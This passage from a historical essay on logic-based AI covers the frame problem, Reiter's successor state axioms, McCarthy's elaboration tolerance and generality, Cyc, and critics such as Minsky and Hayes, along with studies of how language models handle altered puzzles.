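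Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to create, so switching to either logic does not help. They had already found the problem using a different notation for time. They attributed it to the lack of a preference for the expected outcome, in which exceptions happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built this preference into a new logic, and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a form of circumscription that could minimise earlier exceptions first.

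The preference for late exceptions gives wrong answers when a machine has to explain a past event. Suppose a driver parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Wednesday. If exceptions must come as late as possible, the machine concludes that the car was stolen just before the driver returned. McCarthy later accepted the preference for problems that only involve predicting the future, and acknowledged that ruling out premises about later times is a real limitation. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, one of many responses to the shooting problem, Baker and Ginsberg proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

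Hanks and McDermott also raised an objection that these repairs do not answer. The hope for circumscription had been that one simple addition to logic would pick out the right exceptions in any subject. If people first have to decide which conclusions they want and then design a preference that delivers them, the preference is the real theory, and the logic only records it. This is a strong objection to the hope for a single universal rule but a weaker one to formalisation itself, since Hanks and McDermott could find the fault only because the axioms were exact enough to have unintended consequences.

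### One axiom for each feature

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, dealt with the frame problem without minimising anything. His method gives each feature a single "successor state axiom", which lists everything that can make the feature true or false. The general form, with F for a feature and a for an action, is:

F is true after a ↔ a makes F true, or F was already true and a does not make it false

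The arrow ↔ means "if and only if". Two such axioms cover the shooting story:

- loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load or loaded(s)
- alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

To find out whether the person survives, the machine can work back from the end, replacing each question with one about the previous situation. The person is alive after the shot only if the gun was not loaded after the wait. Since waiting is not loading, the gun was loaded after the wait if and only if it was loaded before. It was, because the previous action was loading it. So the person is dead, and the machine has used only ordinary deduction and the fact that loading, waiting and shooting are different actions. The unexpected version is impossible because the gun's axiom lists no way for it to become unloaded, and a gun can become unloaded only in a way that its axiom lists.

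With 20 actions and 50 features, this takes 50 axioms instead of 980. Each axiom mentions only the actions that affect its feature, so their total length depends on the number of effects. The machine also needs 20 axioms that specify when each action is possible, and 190 statements that one action is not another, which a program can generate.

Reiter's subtitle calls this "a simple solution (sometimes)". One condition is that actions have no indirect effects that the axioms leave out. If moving a table also moves the vase on it, the axiom for the vase's location has to include that. The method also assumes that each list of causes is complete. To add an action that unloads the gun, someone has to rewrite the axiom for "loaded":

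loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load or (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)

A program can do this rewriting from a separate list of effects, so the user may only have to add that unloading empties the gun. The assumption that the list is complete is then built into the program rather than stated in the logic, and any new entry can overturn earlier conclusions.

The qualification problem remains. The axiom for "alive" says that every shot from a loaded gun kills, so allowing for a jammed gun or poor aim requires another revision. Reiter's method therefore solves the counting problem only for actions whose effects and conditions people can state completely. McCarthy's example of the bird in concrete involves a condition that nobody thought to state.

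### Elaboration tolerance

In *Elaboration Tolerance*, a revision of a paper he had presented in 1998, McCarthy (2003) named the property he had been looking for. He called a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that it is convenient to modify facts expressed in it to allow for new phenomena or changed circumstances. The easiest modifications are "additive" ones, which add a sentence and leave the existing ones alone. McCarthy called the alternative "brain surgery" because it requires someone to know the form of the existing sentences and alter them.

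McCarthy tested the idea on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Saul Amarel proposed the usual representation, which describes each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, and a student's program can find the eleven crossings that solve the puzzle. But this representation contains nothing about rivers, boats or people. It calculates the missionaries on the far bank as three minus those on the near bank, which assumes that none can appear or disappear. A programmer who had to solve only this puzzle could write a program that prints the answer, so McCarthy asked for a program that could also handle about twenty variations.

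In one of them, there is an oar on each bank. One person can row with a single oar, but two people need both. A cannibal can fetch the far oar alone, which leaves the original puzzle. With circumscription, a designer can keep the rule about crossing unchanged and add the exception that crossing is abnormal if there are more people in the boat than oars. In Amarel's version, the three numbers don't represent oars, so the programmer would have to redesign the state.

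Another variation has four missionaries and four cannibals, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. This is the easiest change to express in English, but in logic the sentence "there are four missionaries" contradicts the sentence that there are three, so McCarthy had to replace some of the 3s by hand. He also reported Tom Costello's observation that the four-person version would be solvable if the original puzzle had given the boat's capacity as one fewer than the number of missionaries. With three missionaries, the boat still holds two, but with four it holds three and everyone can cross. Two descriptions with the same logical consequences can therefore give different results after the same change. This supports McCarthy's old view that the form of a representation can matter as much as what it can express.

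In a third variation, one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water, so four missionaries and four cannibals can cross. McCarthy proposed adding one sentence to the effect that if a group can cross, it can also cross with Jesus. He called this something of a cheat because the sentence does not mention walking on water. It also fails, though he did not mention this, because the original rule still limits each crossing to two people. If two people other than Jesus could cross, the new sentence would let all three cross, which the rule forbids. It follows that those two cannot cross either. The new sentence therefore restricts the boat further, and the designer still has to edit the old limit.

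McCarthy did not claim to have met his own standard. He said he did not know how to write a situation calculus version that tolerated even most of the variations.

### Nineteen variations in working systems

Lifschitz (2000), in *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator*, handled ten of McCarthy's variations with a program that reasons about actions in a logic of causes. Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2004), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, modelled all 19 variations then on McCarthy's list, using a method borrowed from ordinary programming. A designer defines classes of things, such as boats, and can then define a special kind of boat that inherits everything from the general class except what the designer overrides.

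Some changes were as small as McCarthy wanted. Adding an island took one line declaring it another bank, plus new numbers of people. Other changes required overriding existing rules. Gustafsson and Kvarnström had deliberately written the boat's capacity of two directly into a rule to see how awkward it would be to change. For a boat that holds three, they created a new class of boat and overrode the rule. This leaves the old text intact, but the designer still has to know which rule to override.

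To speed up the search, they had added a rule that at least one group of people must change size at every step, because there is no point in repeating a state. This rule was safe for the original puzzle, but it would have ruled out the solution to the variation with the oars, in which a cannibal rows across for an oar and comes straight back without changing the size of any group. They therefore had to relax the rule.

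Their system solved 17 of the variations. The other two have no solution, but the system could not prove this because it only looks for plans of a length that someone specifies. If it finds no plan of twelve steps, there might still be one of thirteen. Amarel's rigid version does better here, because with four missionaries and four cannibals there are only 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 combinations, and a program can check them all.

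More flexible descriptions can also make the search much slower. The original puzzle took 1.5 seconds to solve on a computer of the time, while the version with the island took 165.5 seconds. In Lifschitz's system, the original took under 18 seconds, while the version in which the biggest cannibal has to travel alone took 9,746 seconds (about 2.7 hours).

These results show that a carefully designed logic can handle a wide range of changes. But the designers already had McCarthy's list of variations, and people translated each one from English by hand. McCarthy wanted a machine that could accept changes its designers had not foreseen.

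### Altered puzzles and language models

McCarthy considered English, combined with what people already know, to be highly elaboration tolerant, but his paper did not cover translating English into logic. A language model doesn't need that translation, so a user can add "there is an oar on each bank" to the puzzle without defining a class of oars or saying that the river has no bridge. Researchers have tested whether a model then solves the altered problem or the familiar one.

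In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek and colleagues changed well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. Models that did very well on the originals often failed on the easy versions, and their errors suggested that they were recalling the original solution. The same models could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently, so the failures came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle rather than an inability to do the reasoning.

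Another test is to keep a problem's rules and change its words. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview planning problems about stacking blocks, and it solved 97.8% of them. When they replaced the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words, it solved 52.8%. The two versions are identical to a logical planner. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that all the newer language models they tested also did worse when the names were meaningless, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. On standard planning problems, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner.

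In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used a version of the river-crossing puzzle with pairs of actors and agents, in which no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. They reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed on a crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They suggested that the model had seen few examples of larger crossings in training. They also reported that models failed completely on larger numbers of pairs.

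Alex Lawsen soon pointed out that some of those larger puzzles have no solution. At most five pairs can cross in a boat for three, but the tests had included six and more. McCarthy had also misjudged the three-person boat, writing in 1998 that four missionaries and four cannibals could cross in it but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee later showed that five can. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited the test to solvable puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, since any number can cross in a boat that holds four.

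Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the failure rates are out of date. The errors on trivial puzzles are still informative because they differ from those of the logical systems. A designer who adds a sentence about a bridge to a set of axioms may have to repair other axioms, but the system then uses the sentence in every deduction where it matters. The models could be given the altered sentence without any repair, but they sometimes answered as if it were not there.

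## Generality and the choice of a logical language

McCarthy's river-crossing axioms had to handle about twenty changes to a single puzzle, but a general-purpose robot would need facts it could use for tasks that nobody had listed in advance. McCarthy called this wider property generality and made it the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture.

### A lecture fifteen years late

McCarthy gave the lecture but never published it. In a draft from August 1971, he observed that much research dealt with one activity, such as chess, or one mechanism, such as tree search. He wanted more work on a general AI that could tackle "any problem doable by a human". He credited Turing with separating this technical problem from "quasi-theological" questions and with recommending general-purpose computers over special machines.

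McCarthy wrote the published text of "Generality in Artificial Intelligence" in 1986 for a book of Turing lectures. He explained in it that the topic had been too ambitious and that he should have reviewed earlier work, as the opening of his draft had promised, instead of attempting something new. He judged the problem of generality to be "almost as unsolved as ever".

The first symptom he named was that a small addition to the idea behind a program often forces programmers to rewrite the program completely, starting with the data structures. Amarel's three numbers for the river puzzle, for example, left no place for an oar. The second was that nobody knew how to make a general database of common sense from which any program could take the facts it needed. Such a database would cover, among other things, the effects of moving objects, what people know about their families, and buying and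 selling.

McCarthy thought the key problem was finding a language for this database. He conceded that the difficulty would arise with or without logic. In logic, it showed up as axioms that were too narrow. But the main obstacle might instead be the labour of writing the facts down, or the search for the relevant ones, which Bar-Hillel had considered the decisive problem.

In 1986 McCarthy quoted his 1958 sentence about abstractions word for word, but used it to support the point that a system should represent its beliefs explicitly. The sentence had originally followed the checkers example and was about what a machine can learn. In 1986 he argued that declarative sentences have objective advantages for any communicator, whether a person, a program or "a creature from Alpha Centauri", and that they have the same advantages inside a machine's memory. He no longer relied on language being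 the only known way to express abstractions.

The main advantage was still that a fact can serve purposes its author did not have in mind. For example, if we hear brakes squeal but no crash, the fact that colliding objects make noise lets us infer that the cars did not collide. The argument works well for a general database, because the people who write it cannot know which programs will use it. It is weaker for a machine with one job, because its designer knows what each fact is for.

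### The General Problem Solver and MYCIN

Newell, Shaw and Simon had looked for generality in the method of solving problems. Their General Problem Solver, first described in 1957, treated every problem as one of rewriting expressions, as a pupil does when turning 2(x + 3) into 2x + 6. They even suggested that improving the program could be a problem of this kind. McCarthy credited them with the first system that kept goals and subgoals separate from any particular subject. But he thought that most problems do not have this form, and that everyday knowledge often does not fit it either. One of his examples, in *Common Sense Knowledge*, is that travel agents know how to book flights. A traveller can use this fact to decide whom to ask, but it is not a rule for rewriting expressions.

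MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, was successful but narrow. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. Its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, death or even patients. MYCIN asked for a patient's name and age but never compared two patients, so it would have been difficult to modify it to learn from its cases.

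If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. MYCIN had no way to represent events in time, so it could not predict when a patient might go home, or plan to bring down a fever before giving a drug that requires a normal temperature. It also lacked the bacteriology that children learn at school. *Bacteriology as an example AI knowledge representation problem* (1985) lists some of the missing facts, including that bacteria descend from earlier bacteria and die when they get hot enough. The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules knew all this, but the engineers had them "compile" it into rules that link findings to treatments without the reasons.

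McCarthy did not claim that this made MYCIN bad at its job, since a doctor would know that cholera patients need other treatment. Two years earlier, in the talk *Programs Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1982), he had said it was unclear whether the program needed common sense or only a few more kinds of things to reason about. His stronger complaint was that MYCIN was hard to extend. Researchers understood the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and its output for any new bacterium was "unrecognized response".

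### From names to sets

If a general database needs a better language, a designer has to decide how expressive that language should be. McCarthy arranged the options on a scale. The first two examples below are his.

| Language | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates with names | Single facts about named things | on(Block1, Block2) |
| Terms | Expressions that refer to one thing by way of another | location(Block1) = top(Block2) |
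| Horn clauses, as in Prolog | Rules with variables and one conclusion | parent(x, y) ∧ parent(y, z) → grandparent(x, z) |
| Full first-order logic | "Or", "not", "all" and "some" wherever they are needed | Either Bill or George is a parent of Sue. |
| First-order logic with sets | Variables that range over collections | There are as many cups as saucers. |

The facts in a production system such as MYCIN are at the bottom of this scale. The last step keeps the same logic but lets sentences be about sets as well. One can then express that there are as many cups as saucers by saying that some set of pairs matches each cup with its own saucer and leaves no saucer over. The rule for the opposition in checkers also needs sets if it is to be short and work for a board of any size. A number of pieces is odd if some set of pairs matches up all but one of them.

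### Why Prolog cannot explain canning

McCarthy used the canning of food to show what Horn clauses leave out. On his definition, a sterile container is a sealed one with no living bacteria inside. In a notation close to English, a Prolog programmer could write:

- sterile(x) if sealed(x) and not live(y, x)
- live(y, x) if in(y, x) and bacterium(y) and alive(y)

Prolog treats "not live(y, x)" as true if it searches for a living bacterium y in x and finds none. If the database lists a thousand living bacteria in a jar, a program with these rules can make the jar sterile only by killing each of them. Some other part of the program would have to supply their names, and nobody has a list of the bacteria in a jar of beans. McCarthy did not mention that the rules can also fail in the opposite way. If the database lists no bacteria, Prolog concludes that any sealed jar is sterile, even if nobody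 has heated it.

With quantifiers, a machine can reason about all the bacteria at once. It needs four premises:

1. ∀x (sealed(x) ∧ ∀y (bacterium(y) ∧ in(y, x) → ¬alive(y)) → sterile(x))
2. ∀x ∀y (heated(x) ∧ in(y, x) → heated(y))
3. ∀y (bacterium(y) ∧ heated(y) → ¬alive(y))
4. sealed(jar) ∧ heated(jar)

Let b be any bacterium in the jar. By premise 2, b is hot because the jar is, and by premise 3 it is dead. Nothing in this argument depends on which bacterium b is, so it applies to all of them, and by premise 1 the jar is sterile. The step from "any b" to "all" is universal generalization, which Prolog does not have. (Some later logic programming languages, such as λProlog, do allow it.)

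A Prolog programmer could add the rule "sterile(x) if sealed(x) and heated(x)". This gives the right answer for jars, but only because the programmer has already done the reasoning, as the doctors had for MYCIN. The bacteriology note proposes a better test, which is whether a program accepts the argument for canning in jars and rejects the same argument for baskets. The program would also need the facts that bacteria travel through the air and that air gets into baskets.

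Someone who cans beans every summer can follow a recipe. Quantifiers matter more for discovering a method like canning or understanding why it works. In 1958, McCarthy had been concerned with discovery.

### The price of expressive power

McCarthy warned that every increase in expressive power makes reasoning programs more complex. The computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman examined this effect in detail in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1985). They pointed out that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. Without quantifiers, a program can decide this, but probably not in a reasonable time in the worst cases. Using English would not help, because the same limit applies to any language that can express as much as first-order logic.

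They argued that the power of first-order logic lies mostly in "what can be left unsaid". Suppose a university's database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373, and no others. A program can find out how many there are by counting. Now suppose we add that csc148 or csc149 or both are also computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. This rules out csc149, so csc148 must be a computer science course, and there are three in total. But the program can't find this total by counting entries, since no entry lists csc148 as a computer science course.

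A small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, compared two simple languages for describing kinds of things. The smaller one, FL⁻, can express descriptions such as "a person who has a child and whose children are all doctors". The larger one, FL, adds a single device that narrows a relation, for example from "child" to "male child" or "rich child". The task in both languages is to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another.

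In FL⁻ a program can do this by comparing the descriptions part by part, in a time that grows with the square of their length. In FL that is no longer enough. Take these two descriptions, which simplify an example of theirs:

- A: a person whose children are all doctors
- B: a person whose children are all rich, and whose rich children are all doctors

Everyone who fits B also fits A, but no single part of B requires all the children to be doctors. The program has to combine two parts, and longer descriptions can require far more complicated combinations. Brachman and Levesque proved that the task in FL is as hard as deciding whether one sentence of propositional logic follows from another. Every known method for deciding this takes exponential time in the worst case, and 100 separate statements can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations. They called this sudden jump in difficulty a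 "computational cliff". The cliff is hard to foresee, because FL⁻ stayed tractable when they added devices that seem more powerful and can express "a person with at least two grandchildren".

Levesque and Brachman concluded that no language is best for everything, and that researchers should keep designing restricted ones. Some tasks need quick answers, such as a robot finding out whether it is raining, while a mathematician may be willing to wait months for a proof.

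Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that such restrictions destroy the generality that a general-purpose system is supposed to have. They could not define many important concepts in one of the restricted systems they had worked with. Users had to either enter these concepts as undefined terms, which the system could not classify, or express them outside the system with their own methods, which brought back the slow reasoning that the restrictions were meant to prevent. Doyle and Patil proposed judging a system by how useful its conclusions are, given the resources needed to reach them, rather than by how slow it is in the worst case.

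Experience has since supported them on speed. The programs engineers use to check chip designs routinely solve propositional problems with huge numbers of variables, although the worst cases are as hard as ever. McCarthy also agreed with them. He believed reasoning programs would eventually need the full use of quantifiers and sets, with control methods strong enough to keep the search manageable, but he did not have such methods.

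The trade-off also complicates McCarthy's 1958 argument. A richer language can make an abstraction short enough to state, and perhaps to discover, but a machine may then need much longer to work out what follows from it.

### Sentences as objects, and contexts

Even first-order logic needs an extra device before it can describe goals and beliefs. Suppose a robot has to build a tower with Block1 on Block2 and Block2 on Block3. It should put Block2 in place first, so a designer might write:

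precedes(on(Block2, Block3), on(Block1, Block2))

In ordinary first-order logic, on(Block1, Block2) is a sentence, so it cannot be used as an argument, which must refer to an object. To use it as one, McCarthy treated it as the name of an object, the goal of having Block1 on Block2. Turning sentences and similar things into objects is called reification. It lets a machine reason about what people know, believe and want, but it makes the reasoning more complicated, partly because naming a goal or a belief does not assert that it is true.

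McCarthy also used reification to deal with critics who can always find an exception. If someone writes an axiom about "on" for the sentence "The book is on the table", a critic can ask what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity there must be in a spacecraft for the word to apply. Bar-Hillel had raised a similar difficulty about "at". An axiom that answered every such question would be too long for everyday use, and the critic could probably still find another exception.

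McCarthy therefore proposed to treat every sentence p in a machine's memory as an abbreviation for

holds(p, C)

where C is the name of a context. Watson is a doctor in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, for instance. The machine could enter a context, reason there without mentioning it, and attach its name to the result on leaving. Facts would carry over to narrower contexts unless someone had stated an exception. By default they would also carry over to wider ones, though the rule that birds fly would have to stay behind if the wider context included places without air.

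McCarthy later worked through an example with blocks in *Notes on Formalizing Context*. A small theory states, without mentioning time, that a block is above any block it is on. A larger theory deals with changing situations and contains on(A, B, S0), which means that A is on B in situation S0. Linking rules translate between the two. The machine enters the context of S0, where the fact is written on(A, B), and concludes above(A, B). When it leaves the context, it records above(A, B, S0). The small theory can therefore be written without adding a situation to every sentence, and other programs can still use it.

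McCarthy thought that there is no most general context, just as standard set theory has no set that contains all the others. Set theorists can prove their claim by constructing a larger set from any given set, but McCarthy had only examples and the experience that a critic with a little ingenuity can usually find a wider context in which an axiom fails. The examples are persuasive, though, and they imply that nobody could finish a database of axioms that are true without qualification. McCarthy wrote in a draft from the same year, *Notes on Formalized Contexts* (1986), that a general database of common sense in logic requires a formal treatment of context.

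McCarthy wanted machines to be able to step outside their current context, as people did when they imagined weightlessness long before space travel. His notation allows a machine to do this by treating its present beliefs as true in one context among others. He called the question of when and how it should do so "entirely an open subject".

### Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started the largest attempt at a general database of common sense, "knowing we had little chance of success". In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten axioms covering some 100,000 concepts. The axioms state things hardly anyone would bother to write down, such as that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

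Lenat's team wrote the axioms by hand because they thought a program could not learn from text unless it already had a good deal of knowledge. To interpret "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" correctly, it needs the rough sizes of boxes, writing pens and enclosures. The team planned to supply enough knowledge by hand that programs could take over in the mid-1990s, reading and learning for themselves.

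The language that Cyc's builders used moved up McCarthy's scale over time. They started with frames like Minsky's, but these were awkward for sentences such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or "Every married person married someone", so they moved to first-order logic with some extensions. At first they also put all the axioms into one large pool. They later assigned each axiom to explicit contexts, because even "you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false in the dark and during heart surgery. McCarthy adopted the notation for contexts that Lenat's colleague R. V. Guha had built into Cyc. The builders thus arrived at much the same devices that McCarthy had recommended, because a large project needed them in practice.

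Lenat and his colleagues on Cyc were less strict about logic than McCarthy was. An axiom in Cyc is usually true only by default, and the system compares arguments for and against a conclusion. Cyc has several small theories of time and causation that cover common cases, instead of one general theory of each. Lenat also gave up completeness, so Cyc can miss some conclusions that follow from its axioms, but this allowed a more expressive language and faster reasoning.

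By 1995 the Cyc team had working prototypes. One checked personnel records for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born. Another helped users find information without knowing which database held it. Lenat had hoped that learning would soon take over from handwritten axioms, but more than twenty years later people were still the main source of Cyc's knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use after 31 years. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years.

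Lenat came to think that Cyc should work alongside language models. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) wrote that Cyc could reason in real time in higher-order logic, which is more expressive than first-order logic, and could show every step and the source of the knowledge it used. They argued that language models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, and that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two approaches. Outsiders have had little chance to test the claims about Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Lenat's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside his company as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed.

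Critics have given different reasons for Cyc's limited success. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written at the US defence research agency DARPA, Gunning (2018) called Cyc impressive but said it had not become a generally useful source of common sense. He mainly blamed the brittleness of symbols, whose sharp boundaries never quite match human concepts, and added that developers always had to adapt Cyc's general categories to their own application. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) objected that even a vast store of facts is not common sense. They compared systems like Cyc to "fact calculators", which draw conclusions when a user asks but have no goals or history of their own to determine which facts matter and when. Liu, the harshest of these critics, says there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

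Gunning's point about adaptation describes McCarthy's second symptom, since a general database should serve a new program without being adapted. It also counts against McCarthy's view that the key problem is the language, because Cyc had quantifiers, reification and contexts by the mid-1990s and still was not general. McCarthy could have answered that nobody had yet worked out contexts properly, as he said of his own proposals. But the critics mostly complain about how well symbols fit human concepts and how a system decides which facts to use, and a more expressive logic would not obviously help with either.

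### What would have discouraged McCarthy

When McCarthy wrote that significant success in generality by nonlogical approaches might discourage him, he had little reason to worry. The General Problem Solver had not proved general, MYCIN could not incorporate a new bacterium, and Friedberg's random changes to programs had achieved almost nothing. McCarthy did not define "significant success", but his two symptoms of a lack of generality suggest a reasonable test. One store of knowledge would have to serve programs its makers had not planned for, and a small addition to a program's task would have to require only a small change to the program.

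Large language models, which learn from text rather than axioms, come much closer to passing this test than Cyc did. The same model can answer questions about medicine, families and shopping, and a user can usually change its task by adding a sentence to the prompt, although models have sometimes ignored sentences added to famous puzzles. McCarthy died in 2011, before these models existed, so he could not judge whether their success should discourage him.

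## Critics of logic and of explicit representation

Language models did not get their generality from handwritten axioms, and critics had doubted since 1958 that any machine would. In the Teddington discussion reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), Selfridge questioned deductive logic and said he thought Minsky had made the same point that morning. Minsky later led the opposition at MIT, where researchers doubted that a machine should store its knowledge as sentences that don't specify how to use them. Later critics went further. Drew McDermott argued that too little of thinking is deduction, and Hubert Dreyfus and Rodney Brooks denied that everyday competence depends on stated facts at all.

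### Too many facts for a uniform search

In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) criticized programs that use the same proof method for every subject. A typical program might be given the axioms of group theory, or statements about pencils being at desks and desks being in houses. The second example seems aimed at the advice taker. Such a program performs acceptably with a few carefully chosen facts, but with more facts it "grinds to an exponential stop".

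Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert thought the remedy was better organised knowledge rather than faster computers or more powerful general methods. They described an engineer who begins with a "fairy tale" in which all bodies are perfectly rigid and there is no friction. The equations give an absurd result, infinite resistance at one frequency. The engineer keeps this result because experience suggests that the real system has a resonance near that frequency. A second model, with some damping, gives a pair of finite resonances instead. The engineer has learned something true from premises known to be false, by knowing when to trust each model. Minsky and Papert called such simplified models micro-worlds and planned to build a collection of them.

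McCarthy could have accepted nearly all of this. He and Hayes had already called the missing knowledge an epistemological problem, the word Minsky and Papert used for their strategy. Their complaint applies more to the search in programs like QA3 than to McCarthy's logical sentences. Like McCarthy, they wanted improving a machine to be less like programming and more like telling someone what to do. They gave the example of a child who hears just once that elephants in Brazil have two trunks and may insist a year later that they do not.

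Minsky and Papert came closest to McCarthy's claim about simple representation when they discussed a program by their student Patrick Winston, which learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. It described each scene as a network of parts and relations. After five examples, its description of a column required a neatly aligned stack of three blocks. The sixth example was a column of four. The smallest class available to the program that contained both "three" and "four" was "integer", so it changed the description to allow any number of blocks. Changing one item in a short description thus extended the concept to endless new cases. Minsky and Papert admitted that this might be a rash generalization. The program could make it only because someone had given it the concept of an integer. Still, they thought it crucial for a learner to be able to describe a concept as well as recognise examples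 of it, because the learner can compare, combine and reason from descriptions.

### Planner and the quarrel over procedures

Carl Hewitt, also at MIT, designed the programming language Planner, which he presented in 1969, to store facts together with instructions for using them. Take the rule that everything inside a closed building is closed. A Planner programmer could write it in either of two ways:

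- To show that x is closed, find the building that x is in and show that the building is closed.
- On learning that a building is closed, record that everything inside it is closed.

The first version runs only when there is a question, while the second runs as soon as a fact arrives. The programmer can choose whichever suits the task and recommend which rules to try first. This guidance lets the program avoid many useless deductions. Terry Winograd used a partial version of Planner in SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated world of blocks in English and moved the blocks on request.

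Someone may need the rule for a third purpose, such as inferring that the museum is not closed because its café is open. The sentence in logic supports this inference, but neither Planner procedure does, so a programmer would have to write another. McCarthy had claimed this advantage for declarative sentences in 1958. Planner also backed up automatically after a failure, which Gerald Sussman and McDermott thought encouraged wasteful searches. They wrote Conniver, a language that gave the programmer still more control.

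In a 1975 essay on frames, Winograd tried to settle the "declarative/procedural controversy". He granted that a fact stated once can serve many purposes, and that separate facts are easier to add and to communicate. Procedures make it easier to express how to do something and which shortcuts are safe. He thought the underlying conflict was between modularity and interaction. Designers want to change one piece of knowledge without touching the others, but the pieces must work together closely for the machine to think quickly. He proposed arranging concepts from general to specific and attaching procedures to them, so that a program could use a procedure where it had one and reason from the facts elsewhere. This allows both modularity and interaction, but the designer still has to foresee which uses warrant a procedure.

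### Minsky's frames and his case against logic

Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, argued that psychologists and AI researchers had been working with pieces of knowledge that were too small. He proposed instead the frame, a data structure for a familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the details, conditions on what may fill them, and default fillers that apply until better information arrives, so someone who hears about a party can assume at once that there will be a cake. The frame also includes advice on how to use it and what to do if an expectation fails.

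An appendix to the paper gives Minsky's case against logic. He complained that nobody could specify when McCarthy's airport system should make the deductions its axioms allowed. His example was the advice not to cross the road if a car is coming. A logical system would have to prove that no car is coming, and there is usually no such proof. In Planner, a programmer can order a limited attempt to prove that a car is coming, and let the machine cross if the attempt fails. People behave this way too, but it is only as safe as the attempt is thorough, because a program that never looks left can miss a car coming from that side.

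Minsky also objected that logic is monotonic, meaning that new axioms never remove existing theorems. He argued that axioms about relevance would therefore leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". McCarthy and others later met this objection by changing the logic.

Minsky's example of nearness, which raises the same problem as Bar-Hillel's objection to "at", is harder to answer in that way. A chain of places, each near the next, can end far from where it began. One might want a machine to stop after about three links unless it has a good reason to continue. That is advice about deduction rather than a fact about places. Minsky wanted to store such advice "in the declarative corpus", where the machine could examine it. McCarthy had promised exactly this for the advice taker in 1958, so Minsky was in effect criticising logicists for not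 having built it.

Minsky also rejected the demand for consistency. He told of a mathematician who learned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox and replied, "Ah, but I shall not take that step." Minsky thought that much ordinary knowledge is like this, useful as long as one knows where to stop. He doubted that a collection of small, independently true sentences could represent it.

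Minsky conceded a good deal to McCarthy. He agreed that nobody knew enough about the content of common sense, with or without logic, and he named McCarthy's essays as steps towards finding out. He also accepted that thinking needs something like deduction, and he was at least as suspicious of numbers as McCarthy was. "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it," he wrote, which explains why a program like Samuel's could do little with a score except compare it with other scores. In his appendix, he therefore argues against sentences that stand alone, but not against the claim that machines must represent abstractions simply. If anything, frames extend that claim, since choosing a single frame brings in many expectations at once.

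### Hayes's defence

Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, replied in "In Defence of Logic" (1977) that the critics had confused logic with one way of using it. A logic determines what sentences mean and what follows from them, but it does not require a program to search by resolution or any other uniform method. Hayes also argued that any notation for knowledge needs an exact account of what its expressions mean, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a program is using them correctly. Most of the new notations lacked one.

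In "The Logic of Frames", two years later, he argued that most of a frame is a piece of predicate logic in different notation. The birthday party shows how the translation works:

| Part of the frame | In logic |
|---|---|
| The guest of honour must be a person. | party(x) ∧ honours(x, y) → person(y) |
| Every party has a guest of honour. | party(x) → ∃y honours(x, y) |
| There is a cake unless something suggests otherwise. | party(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → ∃y (cake(y) ∧ at(y, x)) |

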